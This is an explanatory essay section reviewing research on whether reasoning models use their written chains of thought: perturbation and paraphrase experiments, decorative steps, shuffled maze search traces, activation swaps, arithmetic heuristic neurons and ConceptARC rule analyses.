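In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, the best evidence that the models were checking their reasoning is what they wrote after a change to the chain. In undisturbed chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. After most changes this share jumped, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead removed expressions of doubt, the models continued in the more confident style, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Adding the word "Wait" helped the models recover, raising the recovery rate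 by 20.5 percentage points on logic problems when an unrelated opening came very early in the chain.

The effect of "Wait" shows that the text can influence the outcome, but not that a model uses the content of its steps. The word may simply make a fresh attempt more likely. The harm from paraphrasing is also hard to interpret, because paraphrasing rewrote the whole chain while the other changes affected a single step. Taken at face value, the harm is a failure of invariance inside the process, since the paraphrases kept the meaning.

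A simpler explanation for much of the recovery is that models started again from the question, which was still in the prompt. von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so starting again could succeed. They also let models continue each other's altered chains. QwQ-32B recovered 97.1% of the time from the smallest model's chains, almost as often as from its own. The smallest model recovered 67.1% of the time from QwQ-32B's chains, compared with 65.3% from its own. Recovery therefore depended far more on which model took over than on the text already written. A more informative experiment would use problems that a model can solve only with the help of its earlier steps, so that starting again would usually fail.

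### Steps with no measurable effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tried to measure how much each written step contributes to the model's answer. They cut the chain off after a step, prompted the model to answer, and compared the probability of its original final answer with and without slight changes to the numbers in that step. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was needed, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too, to see whether the step could lead to the answer with less support. The step's score is the average size of the two differences.

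Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.9 to 0.7 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.5 to 0.1 when they are not. The step's score is the average of the two drops, 0.2 and 0.4, which is 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% of those written by Kimi-K2.6 scored that low.

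Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of a model's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it, so the score measures something real. That alone doesn't show that the low-scoring steps were useless, because the model may have needed them to find the others, much as a mathematician's dead ends can lead to a proof that doesn't mention them. But Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on 300 of its shortened chains. On new MATH problems its chains became a third shorter, falling from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper describes this as a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly the share that remained.)

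A low score can still have several causes. If a model silently corrects the altered number, the step looks decorative for the same reason that a recovered answer looks robust. Repetition can also hide a step's influence. Suppose a chain works out that Oliver picked 88 kiwis on Sunday and later repeats the calculation as a check. Altering only one 88 may leave the total at 190, although altering both would change it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) finds that changing a single step hardly ever has a meaningful effect, and attributes this to such redundancy. Zhao and colleagues partly allow for it by also altering the earlier steps, and describe their method as approximate.

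Some steps may have no effect because the model has already settled on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often move suddenly from changeable guesses to one stable answer, well before the chain ends. Stopping there shortened chains by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. This is consistent with the early steps producing the answer and the later ones only presenting it. But Zhao and colleagues found useful and decorative steps mixed together, with later steps scoring higher on average, so this explanation probably doesn't fit every model.

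### Search records from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) asked whether intermediate text has to be about the problem at all. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of how the A* search algorithm explored it, and a correct path. For a second group of models, they shuffled the records so that each described a search through the wrong maze.

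| Training data | Mazes without loops | Mazes that may contain loops |
|---|---|---|
| Path with the correct record | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Path with a record from another maze | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Path only | 10.0% | not given |

The figures are the share of new mazes of the same type that each model solved. For mazes without loops, writing a record first made a very large difference, but it didn't matter that the record was about a different maze.

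The models trained on correct records sometimes produced invalid records, even when they found a valid path. On the mazes that may contain loops, 81.1% of the records that came with valid paths were valid. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of mazes solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid records fell to 43.4%.

This is good evidence against the assumption that intermediate text can help only through its meaning. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than meaning. That would explain another of Valmeekam and colleagues' results, in which shuffling a small share of the records lowered a model's accuracy, while shuffling nearly all of them restored it.

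But Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the records before training. They did not train a model on correct records and then make it read irrelevant ones. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use intermediate text in a way unrelated to its meaning, but it does not show whether a model trained on meaningful steps relies on them.

A model that writes irrelevant text may still be reasoning. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study from New York University in which rows of dots worked about as well as a readable chain of thought. The extra tokens may let a network do more computation, in which case any reasoning happens in the activations.

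### Swapping a value inside the network

To study activations, researchers can propose an algorithm and test whether the network's internal values play the same roles as the algorithm's. Suppose we think a model solves the kiwi problem by working out Sunday's number, and that a particular group of activations holds it. We run the model on the original problem, where Sunday's number is 88. We then run it on a version with 50 kiwis on Friday, so that Sunday's number is 100 and the total is 208. Finally, we rerun the original and replace that group of activations with the values from the second problem. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer

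44 + 58 + 100 = 202.

202 is not the correct answer to either problem, so the model could hardly have recalled it. A program that computes three times Friday's number plus Saturday's has no separate value for Sunday, so we couldn't get 202 by replacing that value.

If such swaps keep producing the predicted answers, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, a simpler description whose parts respond to interventions in the same way. The predictions also have to succeed on pairs of problems that weren't used to find the activations, because with many thousands of activations to choose from, some group could fit a few examples by chance. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses such swaps on addition and subtraction, replacing one of the numbers or the operation.

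Researchers also look for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to simple numerical patterns and make certain answers more likely. They linked one neuron, for example, to results with a particular pattern of digits and to results within a small range.

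In a simplified example, a model has to add 44 and 58. One group of neurons raises the probability of answers from 98 to 107, and another raises the probability of answers that end in 2. Only 102 fits both, so it gets the highest probability, although no neuron has added the two numbers.

Later work has not settled how typical this is. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, some studies point to heuristics and others to more orderly mechanisms, such as separate pathways for different digits, and there is still no unified account.

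Newer studies also look at how general these mechanisms are. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons handle arithmetic in symbols, ordinary text and computer code, which is a question about the mechanism's invariance. A model that answers correctly in all three formats could be using one skill or three. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compares circuits for different tasks by measuring how much they overlap and by testing whether a circuit found for one task accounts for behaviour on another.

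### When does a bag of heuristics become an algorithm?

Parts that are each heuristics can still add correctly together. In the example above, one group of neurons narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, and the other supplies its last digit. Exactly one number in any ten consecutive numbers has a given last digit, so the combination must give the correct sum as long as both groups are accurate. It would be reasonable to call this combination a method of addition. A calculator is also made of simple parts, none of which can add large numbers alone.

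A more useful difference between an algorithm and a collection of heuristics is how they behave outside the familiar range. Column addition uses the same few steps for every column, so it works for numbers of any length. A collection of neurons that each cover certain numbers may fail outside those numbers. Damage would also affect them differently. Disabling the carrying step in column addition would make it fail on every sum that needs a carry, while disabling one heuristic would mainly affect the sums it covers. Both predictions are testable, but testing the second requires access to the network. Many systems will probably fall in between, with heuristics broad enough to act like an algorithm over a limited range.

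It is also unclear how much this matters for reasoning. Most adults recall that 7 × 8 = 56 without working it out, and we don't conclude that they can't reason about a word problem that requires it. Knowing how a model adds 44 and 58 does little to explain how it came to double Friday's number.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute compared models' answers with the rules the models stated. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit for each colour.

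In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and the rule gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

The researchers classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or incorrect. The table gives percentages for puzzles presented as text to models that could run Python.

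| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grids | 75.6 | 55.0 | 60.4 | 73 |
| *Of the correct grids:* | | | | |
| Intended rule | 72.7 | 80.3 | 72.4 | 91.1 |
| Unintended rule | 20.9 | 9.5 | 19.7 | 3.9 |
| Incorrect rule | 6.3 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| *Of the wrong grids:* | | | | |
| Intended rule | 9.4 | 29.6 | 5.8 | no data |
| Unintended rule | 52.1 | 20.8 | 25.3 | no data |

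More than a quarter of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The reverse also happened, most often with Claude, which stated the intended rule for nearly 30% of the grids it got wrong. When the models saw the puzzles as images, o3's accuracy fell to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. The corresponding figures were 6.9% and 14.4% for Claude, and 5.8% and 23.5% for Gemini. Accuracy therefore overstated how well the models found the intended abstractions in text and understated it in images.

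The comparison with people is less certain. The human column leaves out the 19% of rules for correct grids that the researchers couldn't classify. Depending on what those rules were, people gave both the correct grid and the intended rule for between 54% and 68% of the puzzles, compared with 55% for o3. People also saw coloured images, so they had no digits to exploit.

Beger and colleagues found that the model's stated rule matched its grid in 92 to 98% of the cases they checked. This suggests that the rules produced the answers, but a model could also produce a grid in some other way and then write a rule to fit it. In Helff and colleagues' renaming test, a program ran the model's written rule, so the rule certainly produced the result. Running the stated rules for these grid puzzles would remove much of the doubt. The rules also varied between attempts. On a sample of 48 puzzles, each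 model's rule received the same classification in all three runs only about 55% of the time.

An unintended rule isn't evidence that a model failed to reason. Gemini's rule about sizes and colour numbers takes some working out, and several rules can fit a few examples. Beger and colleagues do not call such rules incorrect. They were testing whether models form the same abstractions as people, which is a narrower question than whether models reason.

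The stated rules did suggest a good behavioural test. Many of them relied on the colour digits, so the team replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" in two related benchmarks and gave both versions to GPT-5.2. Its average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the easier benchmark and from 23% to 15% on the harder one. We would expect a drop if the model had been using the digits as numbers, though the symbols may also have been slightly harder for it to read.

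### Which changes inside should matter?

Researchers can use process evidence to separate explanations that no set of answers could distinguish, but they still have to decide which changes are relevant. von Recum and colleagues had to assume that a paraphrase should make no difference to a chain of thought. Beger and colleagues had to specify which rule each puzzle was meant to elicit. For the kiwi problem, we had to propose that a model works out Sunday's number before we could look for it.

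That last choice could easily mislead us. A pupil who notices that the total must be three times Friday's number plus Saturday's understands the problem well but may never think of the number 88. If swapping Sunday's number has no effect on a model, we can reject one proposed algorithm, but the model may have used another that is just as sound. Changing "twice" to "half" would help show whether the model had worked out the shorter formula or merely stored it.

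One successful swap is no more conclusive than one correct answer, since a mechanism that works for a single pair of problems could be specific to them. We want the same mechanism to operate when the names change and to adjust when the structure does, so we repeat the surface and structure tests on internal values instead of answers. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why both kinds of evidence are needed. It introduces 1,600 new grid puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If it had solved each grid independently at its average rate of 63%, it would have solved all ten about 1% of the time, so it seems to have had a reliable method for some puzzles but not others.

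The same model tended to have similar activations for puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects. At the layer where this was clearest, a puzzle's activations were closer to those for a puzzle with the same operation than to those for one with a different operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Controlling for visual similarity lowered this only to about 72%. This is some evidence that the model has general concepts of these operations, but Mondorf and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed, so they describe the link to behaviour as a correlation. The model may represent an operation without using that representation to solve the puzzle, and its uneven results are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

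Limited access also makes the process harder to examine. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a rewritten summary instead. Outsiders can edit the steps and activations of openly available models, but for the systems that produce the most impressive results, they mostly have to rely on the models' answers and explanations.
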